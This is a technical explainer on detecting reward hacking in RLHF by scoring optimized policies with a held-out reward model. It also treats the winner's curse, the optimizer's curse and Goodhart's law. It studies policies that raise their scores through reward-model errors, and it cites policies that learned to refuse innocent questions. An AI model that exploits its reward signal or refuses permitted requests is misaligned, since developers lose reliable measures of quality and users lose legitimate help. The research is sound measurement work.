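# Measuring reward hacking with held-out reward models: exploitation, selection bias and the winner's curse

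## What does it mean to score a policy with a held-out reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. They collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and adjust a language model until its responses score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can do without a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics or coding. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out things like tone and helpfulness.

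A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality, and a language model optimized to raise it may do so partly in ways that don't improve quality. Researchers can check for this with a held-out reward model. They set aside part of the human judgments, train a second reward model on that part alone, and use it to score the optimized language model but not to train it. If the first reward model's score has risen more than the second's, some of the apparent improvement may not be real.

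### From preferences to a reward model

Reward models are trained on preference data. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. The annotator preferred the second answer. Some teams collect rankings instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

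These labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Behind the labels, theorists suppose a quantity that nobody observes, the true reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

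$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. To fit a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. In symbols, they maximize the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

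*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the fitted reward converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, as comparisons accumulate. A finite dataset always leaves some error, and different samples of comparisons will produce somewhat different reward models.

### Two ways of optimizing, and how to measure how far they go

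A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the language model before anyone optimizes it against the reward model.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n=1$ this is the base policy, and larger values select more strongly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used $n$ as high as 2,048 to test how well different scoring methods remain reliable under strong selection. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order leaves the chosen response the same.

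Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy, so that the quantity they maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

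The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. To estimate it, we sample responses from the optimized policy for many prompts, compute the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the base policy, and average the results. The KL distance is zero when the two policies are identical. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping the policies can change its value.

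Many papers treat $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL distance between best-of-n sampling and the base policy. This is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. The derivation replaces each score with its rank among the base policy's responses, written as a fraction $u$ between 0 and 1. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed, while the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The formula is the average logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, taken over best-of-n draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation ignores the chance of drawing the same response twice. With just two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL distance can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any $n$. The formula is close for long responses that are each improbable,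 as long as $n$ is not too large.

KL distance is useful for tracking optimization within one method but is a poor way to compare methods. At the same average reward, a PPO policy is farther from its starting point than a best-of-n policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

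The penalized objective also has an exact solution, which shows how errors in the reward model affect the policy. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an error in the score has an exponential effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as it should be relative to an accurately scored response. In practice the penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and typically saw KL distances below 100, so the penalty removed less than a tenth of a point.

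### What can go wrong with a high score

Reward hacking usually means that a policy reaches a high score through the reward model's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that summaries grew too long when optimized for quality and too short when optimized for factual accuracy. A policy exploits the reward model when its extra score comes from a kind of output that the reward model systematically overrates. If this goes far enough, true reward starts to fall while the score still rises, which is called overoptimization.

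The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was discussing monetary policy when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control.

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Random error in the scores is enough to cause it, even without a systematic flaw. The top-scoring candidate out of many was probably lucky as well as good, so its true reward will on average be lower than its score.

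### The split, step by step

The direct way to detect any of this is to ask people. Bai and colleagues regard it as the rigorous test to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, but that means collecting new labels, which is slow and costly. Experimenters sometimes avoid the expense by appointing a gold score, a stand-in that plays the part of true reward. Gao and colleagues, for instance, let one large reward model supply all the preference labels and treated its scores as the truth. That works in a laboratory setup and is no help to a developer whose labels come from real people. For that case Bai and colleagues used a split of the data they already had:

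1. Divide the preference data into two parts, in their experiment two equal halves. It seems wise to keep all comparisons for one prompt in the same part, since the InstructGPT team found such comparisons to be very correlated.
2. Fit one reward model to each part, with the same recipe. The first is the train reward model and the second the held-out reward model. (Bai and colleagues write "train PM" and "test PM", for preference model.)
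3. Optimize the base policy against the train reward model only, saving snapshots along the way. With best-of-n, raise $n$ in steps instead.
4. At each step, sample responses to a fixed set of prompts and score the same responses with both reward models.
5. Put the two sets of scores on a common scale and plot both averages against the amount of optimization, whether in training steps, in $n$ or in the square root of the KL distance.

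In the 2022 experiment the two curves ran close together early in training and then separated, with the train score on top.

A held-out reward model serves the same purpose as a test set in machine learning. It had no part in training the policy, so optimization cannot have targeted the accidental errors that come from its half of the data. Optimization may still have exploited errors that both reward models share, and Bai and colleagues say the experiments are inconclusive for this reason. Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with only half the comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data generally hold up worse under optimization, so the train reward model in such a test is likely to be weaker than one trained on all the comparisons.

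### Putting two reward models on one scale

Suppose the optimized policy averages 6.3 on the train reward model and 1.1 on the held-out one. The difference of 5.2 is meaningless because each model's zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score a model gives changes none of its predicted choices.

Subtracting each reward model's mean score on a common reference set fixes this. Bai and colleagues used several thousand held-out samples as the reference set. Gao and colleagues used the base policy's own responses, so the base policy's mean score is zero under every reward model. If the base policy in the example averaged 4.1 on the first model and −0.7 on the second, the gains are 2.2 and 1.8, and the gap shrinks from 5.2 to 0.4.

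However, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If the reference set and the evaluation use different prompts, the subtraction can leave a remainder unrelated to the policy. Using the base policy's responses to the evaluation prompts as the reference set avoids this, because each prompt's constant then cancels.

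Centering does nothing about the size of the unit. In principle the formula fixes it, as one point should always mean a 73% chance of winning. Fitted reward models depart from this to varying degrees. Bai and colleagues found good calibration in reward models for helpfulness alone and slight underconfidence in those that also covered harmlessness. If one model's scores are simply twice as spread out as the other's, the same improvement will register as two points on the first and one on the second, and a gap appears out of nothing. One can rescale both models until their predicted probabilities match a shared set of labeled comparisons, or divide each by its standard deviation on the reference set. Writing $A$ for the train reward model, $B$ for the held-out one and $s$ for the chosen unit, the train–held-out gap is then

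$$\frac{\bar r_A(\pi) - \bar r_A(\mathrm{ref})}{s_A} - \frac{\bar r_B(\pi) - \bar r_B(\mathrm{ref})}{s_B}.$$

The two units can give different results because random error also adds to a model's standard deviation. A small gap can therefore depend on which unit is used.

### Three things called "held-out"

Held-out prompts are prompts the policy never trained on. The InstructGPT team split its prompts by user, so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. Testing on held-out prompts checks whether the policy's behavior carries over to new requests. But if the train reward model still scores the responses, a flaw in it can inflate the results on new prompts just as it did on old ones.

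Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which a reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labelers who had contributed to their training data and 69.6% on labelers who had not. These figures describe ordinary responses, but optimization moves the policy toward responses that may be rare or absent in the preference data, so accuracy can be a poor guide to how a reward model scores the optimized policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, and on summarization and dialogue the standard deviation of their accuracies was less than one percentage point. Yet two of these models with different pretraining runs would pick a different winner out of 16 responses more than half the time.

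A held-out reward model is a second model that scores the optimized policy's responses. A careful evaluation would also use held-out prompts.

### What the gap might mean

Bai and colleagues describe the separation of their two curves as overfitting. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints the same plot as an illustration of over-optimization, and in the same chapter explains that the two are different. In overfitting, the metric is sound but the model has learned the peculiarities of its sample. In over-optimization, the metric itself is flawed. A second reward model trained on the other half of the data is well suited to detecting overfitting. It is much less clear that it can detect a flawed metric, because the same annotators labeled both halves under the same instructions, and both reward models may overrate the same things. A gap between the two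 scores could come from exploitation or from the winner's curse, which would appear even if neither reward model had any systematic flaw. The absence of a gap could mean that the policy really improved, or that the two reward models are wrong in the same way.

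## Why does the best-scoring option usually disappoint?

Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, named the winner's curse in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding. They wanted to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned oil companies so little. Thaler (1988) sets out their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average, but vary a lot because nobody can see how much oil is underground. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the company whose experts overestimated the value most.

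Atlantic had learned this from experience. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the company won virtually everything it bid on at one Gulf sale, and the overbidding strained its budget for a couple of years. Before a later sale, several departments each lowered their own figures without knowing the others were too, and Atlantic bought nothing. The engineers eventually settled on bidding about 30% of the estimated value.

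The evidence from actual leases is mixed. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap fits the theory but, as Thaler says, doesn't prove that anyone bid irrationally. One later analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another used different assumptions about prices and interest rates and found that the firms made money, although 12 of the 18 firms studied would have made more by lowering all their bids. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists.

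Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a curse. Thaler distinguishes between a winner who loses money and one who merely gets less than estimated. A company can avoid losing money by bidding well below its estimate, as Atlantic did, but its estimates for the tracts it wins will still be too high on average. *On Competitive Bidding* supports the engineers' claim with a mathematical model and extends it well beyond oil leases. The milder curse, getting less than estimated, is the one that matters for reward models, since a developer who picks the top-scoring response doesn't pay for it in proportion to its score.

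Selection can outweigh a bias in the opposite direction. In an experiment Thaler describes, business students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. On average they guessed that a jar was worth only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. The effect also tends to grow with the number of bidders. Capen and colleagues wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 others.

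### The optimizer's curse

In an auction, many people estimate the value of one object, whereas in best-of-n sampling, one reward model estimates the value of many responses. The organization theorists Harrison and March wrote about this second kind of choice in 1984. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this surprise is disappointing on average.

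Suppose there are $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ and estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and we choose the option $i^*$ with the highest estimate. The theorem has one condition, which is that each estimate is unbiased given the true values:

$$E[V_i \mid \mu_1, \dots, \mu_n] = \mu_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The conclusion is that $E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0$. On average, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate.

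Ben-Haim (2019) gives the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Which option is $b$ depends only on the true values, not on the errors in the estimates, so $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors ever push another option's estimate above that of $b$.

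This isn't true of $i^*$, because the errors partly determine which option it is. An option's unbiased estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors average out if we look at the option every time. But we choose the option mostly when its estimate is too high.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equally large, though these properties affect the size of the disappointment. In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

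Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case after a reader found an error in their simulation. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option scores highest 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

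The winner's curse also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the truth by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always have the same sign, the two estimates are always equal, so picking the higher one has no effect and the average overstatement is zero. So a reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by two points doesn't cause a winner's curse among those responses.

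The unbiasedness condition is hard for a reward model to meet. If we retrained the model many times on fresh samples of preference data, its scores for any given response would have to average out to the true reward. A training recipe that reliably produces reward models that score long answers too highly fails this condition, and we then can't use the theorem to tell how large the overstatement will be. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes the same point about data-driven decisions in general, noting that the classic results cover only estimation errors that come from random noise.

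### Best-of-n with Gaussian errors

If true reward and error both follow normal distributions, we can calculate exactly how much of a best-of-n score comes from true reward. Let the base policy's responses to a prompt have true reward $T$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The train reward model's score is $S = T + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $T$ and has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$.

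Write $\kappa_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All $n$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over that density gives

$$\kappa_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \phi(x)\, dx,$$

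where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), and a computer can evaluate it numerically. For 16 draws it comes to about 1.77. The expected score of the best of $n$ responses is then

$$E[S_{i^*}] = \kappa_n \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

To find the true reward of that response, we need to know what a score tells us about the truth. For normal variables, the average true reward of responses with score $s$ is

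$$E[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s.$$

The fraction is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects true differences. Best-of-n looks only at the scores, so this relationship also holds for the response it selects. Multiplying the expected score by the reliability gives

$$E[T_{i^*}] = \kappa_n \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}, \qquad E[S_{i^*} - T_{i^*}] = \kappa_n \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

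The running example uses $\sigma_T = \sigma_E = 1$ and $n = 16$. The selected response has an expected score of $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$ and an expected true reward of $1.77 / \sqrt{2} \approx 1.25$. The score overstates the true reward by 1.25 on average, so half of the reported improvement over the base policy is real.

The selected response's score is also too high in almost every case. When truth and error have the same variance, the probability that a response's score exceeds its true reward equals the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. For the best of $n$ draws, that fraction averages $n/(n+1)$. With 16 draws, the selected response's true reward is therefore below its score 16 times out of 17.

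With the same two standard deviations, the numbers change with $n$ as follows.

| Responses drawn ($n$) | $\kappa_n$ | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With a single draw there is no selection, so the score is right on average. With more draws the overstatement keeps growing, but the true reward grows too and is always half the score. Both grow slowly, since $\kappa_n$ increases roughly with the square root of $\log n$.

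The next table keeps $n$ at 16 and $\sigma_T$ at 1 and changes the amount of noise.

| $\sigma_E$ | Reliability | Expected score | Expected true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Selecting with the noisiest reward model produces the largest gain in train score but the smallest true improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, one of the two ways to put reward models on a common scale, doesn't help to tell them apart, because every row then shows a gain of 1.77 standard deviations. A reward model that output normally distributed random numbers would show the same gain. In this setting, the train score of a best-of-n policy therefore gives no information about whether the policy has improved.

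### When is the choice still a good one?

In the Gaussian case, only the reported number is wrong. The expected true reward rises with the score, so no other rule based on the same scores would do better on average than picking the highest-scoring of the $n$ candidates. With 16 draws, a perfect reward model would reach a true reward of 1.77 on average. The noisy one in the running example reaches 1.25, about what the perfect one would reach with six draws. The noise wastes some of the computation, but drawing more responses never lowers the expected true reward.

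This depends on the noise being equally large for every response. Suppose five responses each have a true reward of 1, and the reward model's scores for them have a standard deviation of 0.2. Five others each have a true reward of −2, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10. One of the bad responses will get the highest score about 90% of the time, even though all ten scores are unbiased. Shrinkage avoids this by discounting the noisier scores more heavily before comparing them. The choice can also go wrong when the errors have much heavier tails than the true rewards, because an extremely high score then mostly reflects an extremely large error.

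Real reward models can do much worse than the Gaussian formulas predict. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from a small language model and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then dropped to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Independent Gaussian noise of constant size can't produce a decline like that. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, which earn high scores through spurious features.

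### Goodhart's curse and regressional Goodhart

Writers on AI alignment took up the optimizer's curse because an AI system that searches for the highest-scoring action does the same thing as Smith and Winkler's decision maker, but with far more options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on Smith and Winkler's paper and on a passage in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook.

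Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result "Goodhart's curse". Suppose we give a powerful AI system a measure $U$ meant to track what we really value, $V$. Even if the errors in $U$ average to zero, a search for very high values of $U$ will tend to find places where $U$ exceeds $V$. A more capable system searches more possibilities and so finds larger errors. Training that adjusts a policy step by step toward higher scores will also move toward options that $U$ overrates, even without listing them one by one, so the argument extends from best-of-n to reinforcement learning.

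The argument is sound about the overstatement, but an overstated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad outcome, and in the Gaussian case the outcome isn't bad. Goodhart's curse is most worrying when the definition of $U$ contains mistakes that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates these possibilities. In "regressional Goodhart", which includes the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, the measure equals the goal plus noise. "Extremal Goodhart" occurs when very high scores arise only in unusual circumstances, where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Of the other two types, one involves mistaken assumptions about cause and effect, and the other involves adversaries who manipulate the measure. Garrabrant considers the regressional type by far the most benign of the four, and advises still choosing the highest-scoring option when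 no other type is present.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) turned the taxonomy into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They model the regressional type with the same $S = T + E$ as the running example, but keep every option above some threshold instead of only the best one. They call this type the most fundamental because any imperfect measure will show it.

One reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that Goodhart's law wasn't originally about the winner's curse, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some merit, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal, but in the Gaussian case one extra point of score corresponds to the same average increase in true reward at $n = 1{,}000$ as at $n = 4$. It seems better to treat the winner's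 curse as a reporting problem, separate from cases in which optimization makes the measure useless.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also suggests a remedy for the reporting problem. If a second measure has errors independent of the first one's, we can optimize against the first and use the second to find out what we really got. A held-out reward model is meant to be that second measure.

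## What is the gap between the two scores made of?

A held-out reward model can show the true reward we got only if its errors are unrelated to those of the train reward model. When a developer fits the two models to separate halves of one dataset, the errors due to chance in each half are unrelated, but the models also have errors in common. The train–held-out gap reflects only the chance errors. The derivation of this result is our own and builds on the standard bias–variance split, which separates the error a method makes on average from the error that varies with the data.

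### Shared and split-specific error

A training recipe is everything a developer keeps fixed when retraining a reward model, including the annotators and their instructions, the pretrained language model, the fitting procedure and the number of comparisons. Imagine following one recipe many times, each time with a fresh sample of comparisons. The resulting reward models would give somewhat different scores to the same response. Write $\bar r(x,y)$ for the average of these scores and $r(x,y)$ for the true reward. The score from one particular reward model $i$ is then

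$$r_i(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y), \qquad b = \bar r - r, \quad e_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

The shared error $b$ is the difference between the average score and the true reward, and every reward model from the recipe has it. The split-specific error $e_i$ is the rest of a model's error, and by definition it averages zero over fresh samples. The equation holds for any reward model, even if the errors are not normally distributed.

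Suppose annotators prefer long answers more often than the answers deserve. Every reward model trained on their choices will overrate length, and the average overrating is part of $b$. If one half of the data happens to contain several unusually good long answers, the reward model trained on that half will overrate length a little more than average, and the excess is part of $e$.

Split-specific error also includes randomness from training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged between 4.2 and 5.6, depending on the type of prompt. Part of this variance came from constant offsets between the models, which centering removes. But the difference in score between two responses also varied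 across the models, with an average variance of 2.4 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

It seems simplest to let $e$ cover the effects of training data, random initialization and label noise together, because they are awkward to separate. *What causes the test error?* (2020) shows that in the neural networks it analyzes, these effects are far from additive, and the interaction between data and initialization can be large.

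The boundary between $b$ and $e$ depends on what the recipe fixes. If both reward models start from the same pretrained language model, the quirks they inherit from it count as shared error. If each starts from its own pretrained model, some quirks will differ between them and count as split-specific. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the gap in the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues may understate reward hacking because both reward models had the same pretraining data.

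### What remains after subtraction

Let $\langle f \rangle$ be the average of some quantity $f$ over the optimized policy's responses, minus its average over the base policy's responses to the same prompts. Subtracting the base policy's average removes the arbitrary constants in the scores. If a developer optimizes the policy against reward model 1 and holds out reward model 2, the two measured gains are

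$$\text{train gain} = \langle r \rangle + \langle b \rangle + \langle e_1 \rangle, \qquad \text{held-out gain} = \langle r \rangle + \langle b \rangle + \langle e_2 \rangle.$$

True reward and shared error appear in both, so they cancel:

$$\text{gap} = \langle e_1 \rangle - \langle e_2 \rangle.$$

Now keep the policy fixed and average over fresh samples of data for reward model 2. The policy doesn't depend on those samples, so $e_2$ averages zero for every response the policy might give. This leaves

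$$E[\text{gap}] = \langle e_1 \rangle, \qquad E[\text{held-out gain}] = \langle r \rangle + \langle b \rangle.$$

The expected gap is the policy's mean of $e_1$. This is selection bias, since optimization favors responses whose $e_1$ happens to be high. The held-out score is free of this bias, but it still contains $\langle b \rangle$, which cancels out of the gap. If a policy gains score by writing longer answers and both reward models overrate length equally, both scores rise by the same amount.

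A short argument shows that the expected gap can't be negative when the two reward models come from the same recipe. Run best-of-n twice on the same candidates, choosing $y_1$ with reward model 1 and $y_2$ with reward model 2. Each model gives its own choice at least as high a score as the other's choice, so $r_1(y_1) \ge r_1(y_2)$ and $r_2(y_2) \ge r_2(y_1)$. Adding these and rearranging gives

$$\big[r_1(y_1) - r_2(y_1)\big] + \big[r_2(y_2) - r_1(y_2)\big] \ge 0.$$

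Each bracket is the gap from one run, apart from base-policy terms that cancel in the sum. Either gap can be negative by chance, but their sum never is. The two models are interchangeable, so both gaps have the same expected value, which must be at least zero. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if training finds the exact optimum.

Bastani and colleagues reach a matching result for data-driven decisions in general. When analysts optimize a policy with one fitted model and evaluate it with another, the evaluation is biased by the second model's average error on the decisions the policy makes. Their simplest example has unlimited data, so split-specific error disappears. In one version, an outcome rises steadily with a treatment $t$, reaches 1 at $t = 0.9$, and then falls to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line is accurate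 for most treatments, with a mean squared error of about 0.03, but it keeps rising up to $t = 1$. The analyst therefore picks $t = 1$, where the line predicts 0.95 and the true outcome is 0. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and also predict 0.95, so the gap between the two scores is zero even though the entire predicted benefit is an error.

### The running example with a held-out score

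In the Gaussian example, true reward and error each had a variance of 1 across the base policy's responses. The best of 16 responses had an expected train score of 2.50 and an expected true reward of 1.25. We can now divide the error variance into 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for split-specific error, with all the parts independent of one another.

If the parts are normally distributed, each contributes to the winning score, on average, in proportion to its variance. True reward has half the total variance, so it contributes 1.25 of the 2.50. Shared error and the train model's split-specific error each have a quarter, so each contributes 0.625. The held-out reward model's score includes the same true reward and shared error, but its own split-specific error did not affect the selection and averages zero. The expected held-out score is therefore 1.25 plus 0.625, or about 1.88.

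So the held-out model removes half of the overstatement. A developer who trusted its score would still overestimate the policy's improvement by 50%.

The held-out score keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the overstatement, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the error variance that the two models share, which is also the correlation between their errors on the same response. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) derives the same result for a related problem, in which one judge with random errors scores each candidate more than once. If one score selects the winner, another evaluates it, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the evaluation keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the selected error.

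The table below gives the results for different values of $\rho$ when $n = 16$ and the total error variance is 1. True reward is 1.25 in every row.

| Shared part of error variance ($\rho$) | Train score | Held-out score | Expected gap | Overstatement left in held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
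| 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |

The gap is smallest where the held-out score is most misleading.

The formula for selection bias has worked fairly well in a setting without shared error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and selected the best of about four rewrites by accuracy on a small set of questions. They then used separate questions from the same source as an unbiased check. The formula predicted what fraction of the winner's measured advantage over the other rewrites would survive this check, with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. With only 16 questions, the surviving fraction ranged from 1% to 51%. The formula overestimated this fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true effects then weren't normally distributed.

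### When the two recipes differ

The held-out reward model may come from a different recipe, for example because a developer downloads one that another organization trained. Each model then has its own shared error, $b_1$ or $b_2$, which reappears whenever someone repeats that model's recipe. The shared errors no longer cancel, and the expected gap becomes

$$E[\text{gap}] = \langle e_1 \rangle + \langle b_1 - b_2 \rangle.$$

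Exploitation can contribute to the gap to the extent that the held-out model lacks the flaw being exploited. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a clear example. Policies trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness began to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The train reward model scored these refusals high, while the held-out model scored them low. The two models didn't conflict in this way on harmful prompts, where refusing was correct.

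An experiment can also isolate the $b_1 - b_2$ term. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, much like the equation above. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a language model judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They trained the policy on the score with the bonus and kept the original score for reference. The gap between the two is 0.5 times the fraction of responses with the feature, because everything else cancels. That includes the original judge's biases, so this gap can't reveal them.

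Outside such experiments, the gap includes both exploitation and selection bias. In the running example, suppose the held-out model has the same kind of flaw as the train model, but possibly to a different degree. The train score is still 2.50 and the true reward is still 1.25.

| Strength of the flaw in the held-out model, relative to the train model | Held-out score | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
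| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Equal | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Twice as strong | 2.50 | 0 |
| Two and a half times as strong | 2.81 | −0.31 |

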